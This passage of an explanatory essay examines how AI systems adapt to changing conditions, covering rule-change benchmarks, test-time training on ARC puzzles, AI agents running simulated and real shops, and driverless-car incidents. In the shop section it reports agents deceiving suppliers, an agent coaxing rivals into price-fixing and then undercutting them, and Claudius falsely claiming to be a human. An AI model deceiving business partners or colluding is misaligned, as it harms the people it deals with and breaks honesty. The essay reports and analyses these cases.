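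They call the new tasks "fundamentally new", which seems too strong because the tasks were all linear and their coefficients came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the ones in training. A better test of novelty changes the type of function. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves. The model picked the right type and predicted well when it was given a few points from either. Its predictions were erratic when the points came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, unless one of the two dominated. It also did badly on waves that were much faster or slower than usual.

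A line plus a wave is an ordinary pattern. A café with a weekly cycle and slowly growing trade has sales of roughly that shape. A developer can fix this particular failure by adding such sums to the training data, much as developers of forecasting models add artificial breaks, but someone has to anticipate the pattern first. That is a real limit, though these were small networks with deliberately narrow training. A large language model was trained on text about far more kinds of change than its developers could list.

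### Language models when the rules change

Two studies gave language models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and got conflicting results. In this test, players match cards by a hidden rule, such as color, that changes without notice after a run of correct matches. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was much less accurate than people. The models did not improve as they spent more turns under a rule, even though the instructions had warned them that the rule would change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that almost all models found the first rule in fewer rounds than people did. But finding the first rule requires no adaptation, so this result is weaker evidence about adapting to change than the title might suggest.

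*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options, with one rewarded at first and then the other. After the switch, it moved only weakly toward the newly rewarded option on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the old one throughout. Its training data included a similar task with several reversals, whereas this one had a single reversal, so even a small difference in the kind of change may affect how well a model adapts.

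Tests from 2026 are more demanding and use stronger models. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a test that ARC-AGI-3 lacks, one in which the rules change during the test. A model plays a role such as hospital or security manager and chooses one of four responses to each case. It doesn't know which facts about a case matter, but it can invent cases and see how well each response would have done. Partway through, without warning, one fact stops mattering, another starts to matter, and a third reverses its effect.

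Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the eight models, scoring 67 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 62 and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 8. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change lost an average of 27 points immediately after it. Even an ideal player would lose some points then, so the recovery is more informative. In the last two rounds, the six models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

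When Wang and colleagues forced the models to gather more evidence by trying more cases, the average score fell by two points. In over a third of the episodes that allowed the comparison, a model described the rule identically before and after the change. Models were also better at noticing that a new fact mattered than at noticing that a familiar fact now had the opposite effect. According to *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a player who merely memorizes answers has to relearn each one after a reversal, whereas a player who infers that the context has switched can reverse them all after a single mistake.

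The benchmark hides the cases a model has already answered, which makes the task harder than most real ones. When those cases were visible, scores rose by 9 points on average. The experiment included neither a simple rule nor human players, so we cannot know whether either would have done better than the models.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested a simple rule by giving it to models as an instruction. The agents had three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked reliably at any time, and which one it was changed without warning. Instructing the agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score on the main measure of accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction is close to the recency heuristic, so this result looks like strong support for Gigerenzer.

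GPT-5.5's improvement is less striking than it looks because the score multiplies together the share of calls that went to the reliable group after each change. An agent that sends half its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if it completes every job. Before it was given the instruction, GPT-5.5 did roughly this, calling several groups at once, and it completed 69% to 100% of its jobs depending on the sequence of changes. The instruction mostly stopped it from making unnecessary calls. Two weaker models barely improved with the same instruction.

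Models also struggle with familiar tasks when the setting changes. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took computer tasks that agents could already do and changed one thing that a successful solution relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97% to 75%, and the average for seven models fell from 84% to 53%. Some of the drop occurred because the altered tasks need an extra step. But telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, so a large part of the problem was that they failed to work out the change themselves. The comparison may also favor GPT-5.5, because the researchers used it to build the tasks and kept only those it could solve at least once.

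Singh and colleagues then trained a model on tasks with similar hidden changes, and it got better at altered tasks it had not seen. As with the small networks, training on changing tasks improved adaptation to change, at least of the same general sort.

### Training on the puzzle itself

If a model's fixed weights can't produce the right response, a developer can use test-time training, which temporarily changes the weights for the case at hand. Its best-known successes came on the original ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

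Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used the following procedure with a language model:

1. Make practice puzzles. The program hides the answer to one of the example pairs and keeps the others as examples. Three pairs give three practice puzzles.
2. Multiply them. It rotates, flips and recolors the grids and shuffles the order of the examples. Rotations and flips alone turn three puzzles into 24.
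3. Train. It takes a small number of training steps on up to 250 practice puzzles. These adjust only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.
4. Answer. The model solves several rotated or flipped versions of the real puzzle. The program turns the answers back and submits the two most common.
5. Discard. It deletes the adapter and starts the next puzzle from the original model.

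With this procedure, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on 400 public puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. A better base model using the same procedure, combined with a system that writes programs, scored 61.9%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the public puzzles might have been in the base models' training data.

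Test-time training dominated the 2024 ARC Prize contest. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes the entry that scored highest on the contest's private puzzles, and credits test-time training with roughly tripling its accuracy. The organizers' report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks unlike those in their training. That forecast looks doubtful for ARC-AGI-1, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 82.8% on the public puzzles, according to the comparison by Akyürek and colleagues.

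Researchers have since applied test-time training to much smaller networks. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) compares VARC, which has 18 million parameters and treats puzzles as images, with TRM, which has 7 million and refines its answer repeatedly. The small budget below is about 15,000 training pairs per puzzle and the large one about 300,000, counting repeats and altered copies.

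| Network | Best score, no pretraining | Best score, pretrained | Computing time per puzzle, small budget | Computing time per puzzle, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | 35.5% | 40.0% | 2–3 minutes | 29–30 minutes |
| TRM | 19.6% | 37.5% | 1.5–2 minutes | 22–23 minutes |

The times are for one A100, a processor built for AI work. The larger budget improved the score in every comparison, typically by five or six points, but took more than ten times as much computing time. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

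VARC's score without pretraining is remarkable given the variance argument. A network with 18 million parameters, starting from random weights and typically given three example pairs, solved more than a third of the puzzles. This worked because its designers knew that a rotated or recolored puzzle still has a consistent rule, so they could turn three pairs into a thousand variants. The café owner can't create extra days of sales data this way.

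Resetting the network after each puzzle deals with forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what a network learned before. There is some evidence for this risk. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one shared adapter on all the ARC puzzles together, it solved about a quarter fewer than separate adapters did, probably because the puzzles pulled the weights in different directions. Sharing helped on a set of mostly verbal reasoning tasks, however, because practice on one task carried over to others. Changing fewer weights is another option and may be enough for many puzzles. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe a later version of VARC that solves a significant share of them by training only one task-specific input.

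A reset also discards anything useful the network has learned. That matters little on ARC, where the next puzzle has a new rule, but a business would want to keep most of what its model learned last week. Each ARC puzzle also comes with examples that all follow the current rule. But if the café owner trains a model on her last four weeks of sales and the office block opened a week ago, three-quarters of the examples are from before it opened. The extra training would fit the model to those examples too, unless she or the model first identified which ones to exclude.

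## AI agents running a shop

A shopkeeper has to decide what to stock, what to charge and whom to trust while customers, suppliers and rivals keep changing their plans. Nobody can list everything that might happen, so running a shop is closer to Savage's picnic than to chess. Since 2025, several companies have put language models in charge of shops, some simulated and some real. The best models now make money in the simulations. But when researchers tested ordinary stock-control rules with no language model, the rules earned more than four of the five models in the test.

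### A language model with a notebook

An agent is a language model working in a loop. A program sends the model its instructions and the recent history, and the model replies with an action, such as emailing a supplier or changing a price. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the history and prompts the model for the next action. Somebody else has to fill the shelves, but most of a shopkeeper's other work fits this format.

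After some weeks the history no longer fits in the model's input. In-context learning cannot use events that have dropped out of the context, so the agent also gets tools for writing notes and searching them later. It can retrieve information from its own records by searching these notes, or from other people's by searching the web, but neither tool helps if the agent doesn't use it. In one of the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's trading but never reread any of the summaries.

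### Five hundred dollars and a vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025) built that test, a simulation called *Vending-Bench*, at their company, Andon Labs. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email, and instructs a second agent that stands in for a worker at the machine. The main agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, a limit the two best models reached after about 50 simulated days.

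A formula generates the customers' purchases. Each product has a usual price, a usual level of sales and a sensitivity to price. If a drink normally sells ten cans a day and loses 1.5% of its sales for every 1% increase in price, raising the price by 20% cuts sales to about seven cans. The simulator then adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety on offer, and adds noise. The formula stays the same throughout the run.

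Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. The only human player, who had five hours and no prior knowledge of the task, finished with $844. Runs ended after a set number of messages rather than days, and the human's covered only 67 days, but Sonnet also earned more per day. Sonnet's results varied greatly between runs, and in the worst one it sold nothing and ended with $476.

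The collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning but failed because the goods had not arrived yet. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents treated the failure as a crisis. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent announced that the business had closed, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. One o3-mini run spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them.

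Backlund and Petersson found little sign that full memory caused the agents' failures. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory had filled, and a weaker model did worse when they gave it a longer memory. A changing world didn't cause the failures either, since deliveries worked the same way from the first order to the last. The environment was stable, though the agent had little data about its own machine.

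### The 2026 scores

The collapses seem to have become rarer. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and scores only the money in the bank at the end. The benchmark adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism reported the two lowest scores below in early 2026. The others come from the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page and from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

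| Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The leaderboard lists Astra's average over five runs with a margin of about $1,100 either way. If even one run had ended near zero, the margin would have been several thousand dollars.

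Epoch AI writes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled-human performance, based on Andon Labs' estimate that a strong strategy could make around $63,000. Astra has reached about a quarter of that. The estimate shows that there is room for improvement, but it shouldn't be read as a human score, because Andon Labs calculated it (roughly $206 a day for 302 days) and no person earned it by playing.

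Some of the profit also comes from cheating. Andon Labs reports that all three models in its September test deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Real wholesalers would presumably stop delivering to a customer that deceived them, so the scores may overstate what these agents could earn outside a simulation.

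The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts the agents' machines at the same location, so rivals can change each agent's environment. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, averaging $10,530 while they averaged roughly $8,000 each. Reece (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes an earlier game in which all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. An agent would have found no warning of this in months of past sales, but one that understood price-fixing might have expected it.

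### A real shop in an office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop under the name Claudius. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, and the staff could write to it on Slack.

Claudius lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It handed out discount codes to almost anyone who asked and gave some items away. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For about a day, it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who could deliver goods by hand.

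Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and keep customer records. It also had a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the staff could still fool Claudius. After one of them claimed that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

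Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try. The newspaper reported that one of them produced forged board minutes suspending Seymour Cash's authority to approve decisions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt after the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

Andon Labs has since moved on to full-size shops. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna. *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (SFist, 2026) reports that Luna was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna hired two people but didn't schedule anyone for opening day. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote.

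By September, Slashdot was reporting in a headline that the boutique had no customers and was losing money fast. The losses weren't entirely Luna's fault. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A shop that keeps half of its sales revenue after paying for stock would need $15,000 of sales a month just to cover that rent. The founders had told reporters that they didn't expect a profit. The company's café in Stockholm started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a boom after two weeks, but people may visit such a café at first just because an AI runs it.

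### Which mistakes came from change?

Many of the mistakes were lapses of memory or failures to check, including the invented payment account, the unstaffed opening day and the goods that hadn't arrived. These would have been mistakes even in a completely stable world, and better tools and newer models have reduced them.

The discounts, the forged minutes and the false election are different because people deliberately caused them. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them too willing to please. The people in the office were looking for weaknesses, as KataGo's opponents were when they beat it at Go, and they made far more strange requests than ordinary customers would. Human shopkeepers also get conned, and Project Vend didn't include one for comparison.

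Clear cases of a changing environment are harder to find. The best is employees' demand for tungsten cubes. One employee asked for one as a joke, others followed, and Claudius soon had a line of what it called "specialty metal items". No sales history for an office refrigerator would have included such orders. Claudius responded to the new demand by stocking up, as a good shopkeeper would, but it lost money because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

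The record offers little evidence that these agents failed because the world was unstable. It also doesn't show that they can handle instability, since nobody deliberately changed the market to see how long they would take to adjust.

### What looking things up can do

Retrieval gives an agent current facts, but the agent still has to work out what follows from them. Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a refrigerator where employees could take the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, so the fact was in the model's context, but Claudius kept the price at $3.00. Another employee asked why Claudius offered staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

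The agents did better when the information made the right action obvious. Claudius and Seymour Cash were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. When an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, Seymour Cash canceled the plan at once. An agent told that a plan is illegal knows to drop it, but one told that the same drink is free next door still has to work out why anyone would pay. A web search could have found the onion law, but only if one of the agents had thought to check whether the purchase was legal.

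A larger simulation shows the same gap with facts that no model could have learned in training. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with a notebook and a searchable database of their own stock and sales. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks. Some of the products had sold nothing in that time, and the agent ordered 80 more units of one of them when the warehouse already held 2,158. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to send out more units of a product than the warehouse had left, corrected them, and made the same four requests five days later.

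Shi and colleagues caution that such episodes don't establish how common the problem is, but the asset totals are consistent with it being common. In 13 of 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, although the agents had far more information by then. Changes in season and inventory might explain part of the slowdown.

### Stock-control rules on their own

Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures. Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Seymour Cash also set a minimum margin of 50% and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%.

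The minimum margin was weakly enforced because the manager, Seymour Cash, was a language model. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Anthropic had also upgraded the model and the tools, so nobody can tell how much the procedures contributed. Checkout software that blocked any sale below cost would have tested a simple rule more cleanly.

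Anthropic reports no trial of rules without a model, and the only baseline in the first Vending-Bench was the one human player. AutoVend does include such a trial. Its rules start from a classic result in inventory theory, the newsvendor ratio:

share of periods in which stock should meet demand = cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of an unsold unit)

Suppose a drink costs 3 yuan and sells for 5, so a missed sale loses 2 yuan, and storage and spoilage cost 0.5 yuan for each unsold can. The ratio is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, so the machine should hold enough to meet demand in 80% of weeks. If the last 30 days suggest weekly sales of 30 with a standard deviation of 10, the machine needs about 30 + 0.84 × 10 = 38 cans. With 12 left, the operator adds 26 at the weekly visit. Under other rules, the operator chooses products by their past sales and tries small price changes, keeping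 the ones that raise profit.

Everyone started with 40,000 yuan:

| Manager | Final assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation over three runs | Product selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 0.99 |
| Rules alone | 211 | Same result every time | 1.03 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 0.66 |

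All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the rules, and none of the other twelve runs did. The losing models made different mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines stood empty a quarter of the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept its machines full, but it once paid 35 yuan for a visit that added only four items.

The simulation is a poor match for Gigerenzer's explanation, though he could cite the four losing models. Weather, holidays and random shocks move demand from day to day, but customers' underlying tastes at each site stay fixed for all 180 days. The agents also had everything they needed to apply the newsvendor formula themselves. The four models lost to it in a fairly stable world, apparently because they didn't stick to a good policy. The most successful manager was also a language model, which finished with 47% more than the rules.

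The rules use a fixed formula, but they recalculate demand from the latest 30 days. If weekly demand jumped from 30 to 45, their estimate would reach about 37.5 after 15 days and catch up within a month, provided the machine didn't sell out. A simpler rule with a fixed reorder level, such as "order more when fewer than 20 cans are left", would never adjust, and none of these experiments tested one on its own.

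A better experiment would let the rules place every order unless a language model overrode them, and compare this with the rules alone and the model alone. Halfway through, the designers could close an office building and announce it only in a local news story, to test whether the model can connect the story with the machine in the lobby before the rules' 30-day average has fallen.

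## Driverless cars and rare situations

Around the time of his 2022 book, Gigerenzer predicted that we would not get cars that can drive safely in all conditions without human backup. He expected cars that drive themselves in restricted areas, but thought even these would need a stable environment and more predictable people. He suggested that humans might eventually no longer be allowed to drive. According to the notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, he repeated the forecast there and expected cities to change their infrastructure to suit robotaxis.

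Engineers call these two kinds of car Level 5 and Level 4. A Level 5 car can drive on any road and in any weather a human driver can manage. A Level 4 car also does all the driving, and stops safely by itself if something fails, but only in certain places or conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) explains in a letter about Waymo that a manufacturer must state these limits, called the operational design domain, when it applies for a permit.

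Gigerenzer's forecast is correct so far. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and provides about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by Fast Company. All the cars are Level 4. But people who disagreed with Gigerenzer about AI expected this too. Technology and Society quotes Waymo's chief executive in 2018 doubting that anyone would ever reach Level 5. The definition of Level 5 is also so strict that Gigerenzer would still be right if Level 4 cars covered nearly every road in the world.

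His claim about predictable surroundings is more open to challenge. Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and nobody has made those people more predictable. If the cars are safe there anyway, that would count against the stable-world principle.

### Counting miles and counting surprises

Fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much in *Driving to Safety*. If a car has a probability *r* of a fatal crash on each mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

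American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because it requires data on about 96 deaths. The table applies the same formulas to injuries and crashes, and its last column assumes that the cars are about as safe as human drivers.

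| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed if nothing goes wrong | Miles needed to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A larger fleet shortens the wait. One engineer notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding two million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's mileage provides a good deal of evidence about injuries but little about deaths.

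All these figures assume a constant failure rate. If the company changes the software or starts driving on freeways, the earlier miles become weaker evidence about later ones.

Counting miles also doesn't show what share of the situations ahead will be new to the car. Statisticians can estimate this with the Good–Turing method. Suppose engineers log 10,000 unusual events, sort them into kinds, and find that 600 are the only one of their kind. The method estimates that 600/10,000, or 6%, of the next unusual events will be of a kind the fleet has never met. To see why, suppose we remove one event from the log at random. There is a 6% chance that it is the only one of its kind, so that it would have been new to anyone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next event is in nearly the same position, except that it follows 10,000 logged events instead of 9,999.

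This calculation holds even if the world never changes. A perfectly stable city could have an almost endless number of events that each happen once a decade, and the problem would then be a shortage of data, as it was for the café owner with four days of sales. More driving reduces the share of odd events that are of a new kind, but a growing fleet may still run into more of them. If a fleet goes from 1,000 odd events a day to 10,000 while the share that are new halves from 6% to 3%, the number of new ones rises from 60 a day to 300.

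The estimate is too low when the cars move to places unlike those in the log. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds. They could count "construction zone" as one kind or a thousand, and Waymo's experience suggests that one is too few.

### Familiar buses and changed software

The incident that best fits Gigerenzer's view happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began its usual maneuver of pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have realized that she might be under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay stopped after such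 a crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later.

A stopped school bus, by contrast, is a common sight on American roads. Drivers must wait while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator. The software had long included features to avoid holding up buses. A release dated August 20 changed how it predicted the movements of other road users, and afterwards some waiting cars calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on. By November 17, Waymo had updated every car so that waiting took priority. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

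Here the algorithm changed while the world stayed the same, a possibility that the stable-world principle leaves out. Millions of miles of good driving around buses before August were poor evidence of how the cars would drive afterward.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents reported to it had occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

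One of the later cases involved a different kind of error, because the software did better than all the people involved until one of them overruled it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident, which happened one January morning in Austin. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the company's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. The drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus.

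### A power cut, a flood and some cones

On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many froze instead, which is their default in a confusing situation. They waited for help from remote staff, who had far more requests than they could answer. GSMinfo reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a fire crew on its way to the substation lost several minutes moving a stuck car. Workers had to move about 60 cars by hand, and Waymo suspended the service after the mayor demanded it.

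A dead traffic light is ordinary, but hundreds of cars each meeting one at the same time was new. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every 20 hours, and each request takes five minutes. The company then gets 50 requests an hour and needs about four people to handle them. If each car instead asks every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour and the company needs 500 people. A fallback that works for one car can therefore fail for a fleet. Neither of the earlier calculations would have revealed this, because both treat events as independent.

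Waymo's worst incidents of 2026 involved roads that had become undrivable. In April, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood washed it off the road. Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. By October, Waymo said it had solved the problem, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

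Construction zones have been harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognize the zone or given higher priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, changed the software and its handling of planned closures, and resumed on June 25.

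On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The department noted that the incidents came after the earlier corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped freeway driving elsewhere too. On November 20 it announced a recall over closed lanes while it was still working on the fix, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. A second recall concerned officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had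 followed an officer's signals and crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

This is better evidence for Gigerenzer than the school buses are, because a lane that was open yesterday and is closed today is a real change, and people usually understand a row of cones. It also shows a weakness of fleets. Seven Waymos entered the closed lane in a day because they all ran the same software, whereas a person who misreads the cones puts only one car in the lane. Flu forecasts had a similar problem when every model in the ensemble made the same mistake.

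None of these freeway incidents caused an injury, but police and road workers have good reason to worry because a car entering a work zone at speed could easily kill someone.

### Safer on average

Despite all this, Waymo's injury record looks much better than that of human drivers. NPR reports the company's own figures of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. NPR also cites analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that the cars are safer. More recently, the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the fleet's crash rate per mile was falling.

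Tesla, the other large operator in Texas, claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since mid-2025. That is hard to interpret without knowing how far they have driven. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet needs to drive about four million miles without an injury to show that it is as safe as the average American driver, and Tesla still had only 42 driverless cars registered in Texas in May 2026.

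The comparison with human drivers has several weak points:

- Roads. National death rates include rural highways and motorcycles, which have about 20 times the average death rate per mile. Comparing drivers within the same cities removes much of this problem, but Waymo opened freeways to passengers only in November 2025 and has had to leave them twice since, so its record there is short.
- Weather. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas, told KEDT that the companies have concentrated on the Sun Belt. Waymo's most northerly service is in Denver. When a storm makes flooding likely, Waymo keeps its cars off some roads while people go on driving and crashing on them.
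- Comparison group. The average driver is sometimes drunk, and alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Perhaps a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a sober driver.

A rough calculation can test the third objection. If the human rate of serious crashes would also be 41% lower without alcohol, Waymo's rate, which is 9% of the ordinary human rate, would be 9/59, or about 15%, of the sober rate. Its advantage would shrink from 91% to 85%. People also fail to report perhaps a quarter of injuries, which biases the comparison in the other direction by making human drivers look safer than they are.

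The most troubling single case so far involved an ordinary situation. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records an injury. Waymo says that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The company argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators are still examining the crash.

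Driverless cars can be very safe on average and still bad at handling traffic cones because odd situations are rare. Suppose a person has 2 crashes per million ordinary miles and 20 per million odd ones, while a driverless car has 0.4 and 100. The car is five times worse than the person in odd situations. But if only one mile in a thousand is odd, the person averages 2.02 crashes per million miles and the car 0.50. The person would be safer overall only if more than about 2% of miles were odd.

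Gigerenzer could therefore be right that machines handle the unexpected badly but wrong about who should drive. Human error causes more than 90% of crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock, and the errors they list, such as driving too fast or while drunk, can cause a crash on a familiar road. Crash rates leave out some harms, such as the 40-minute wait for the ambulance. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, says these delays take about 20 minutes on average to clear up.

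### General knowledge for cars

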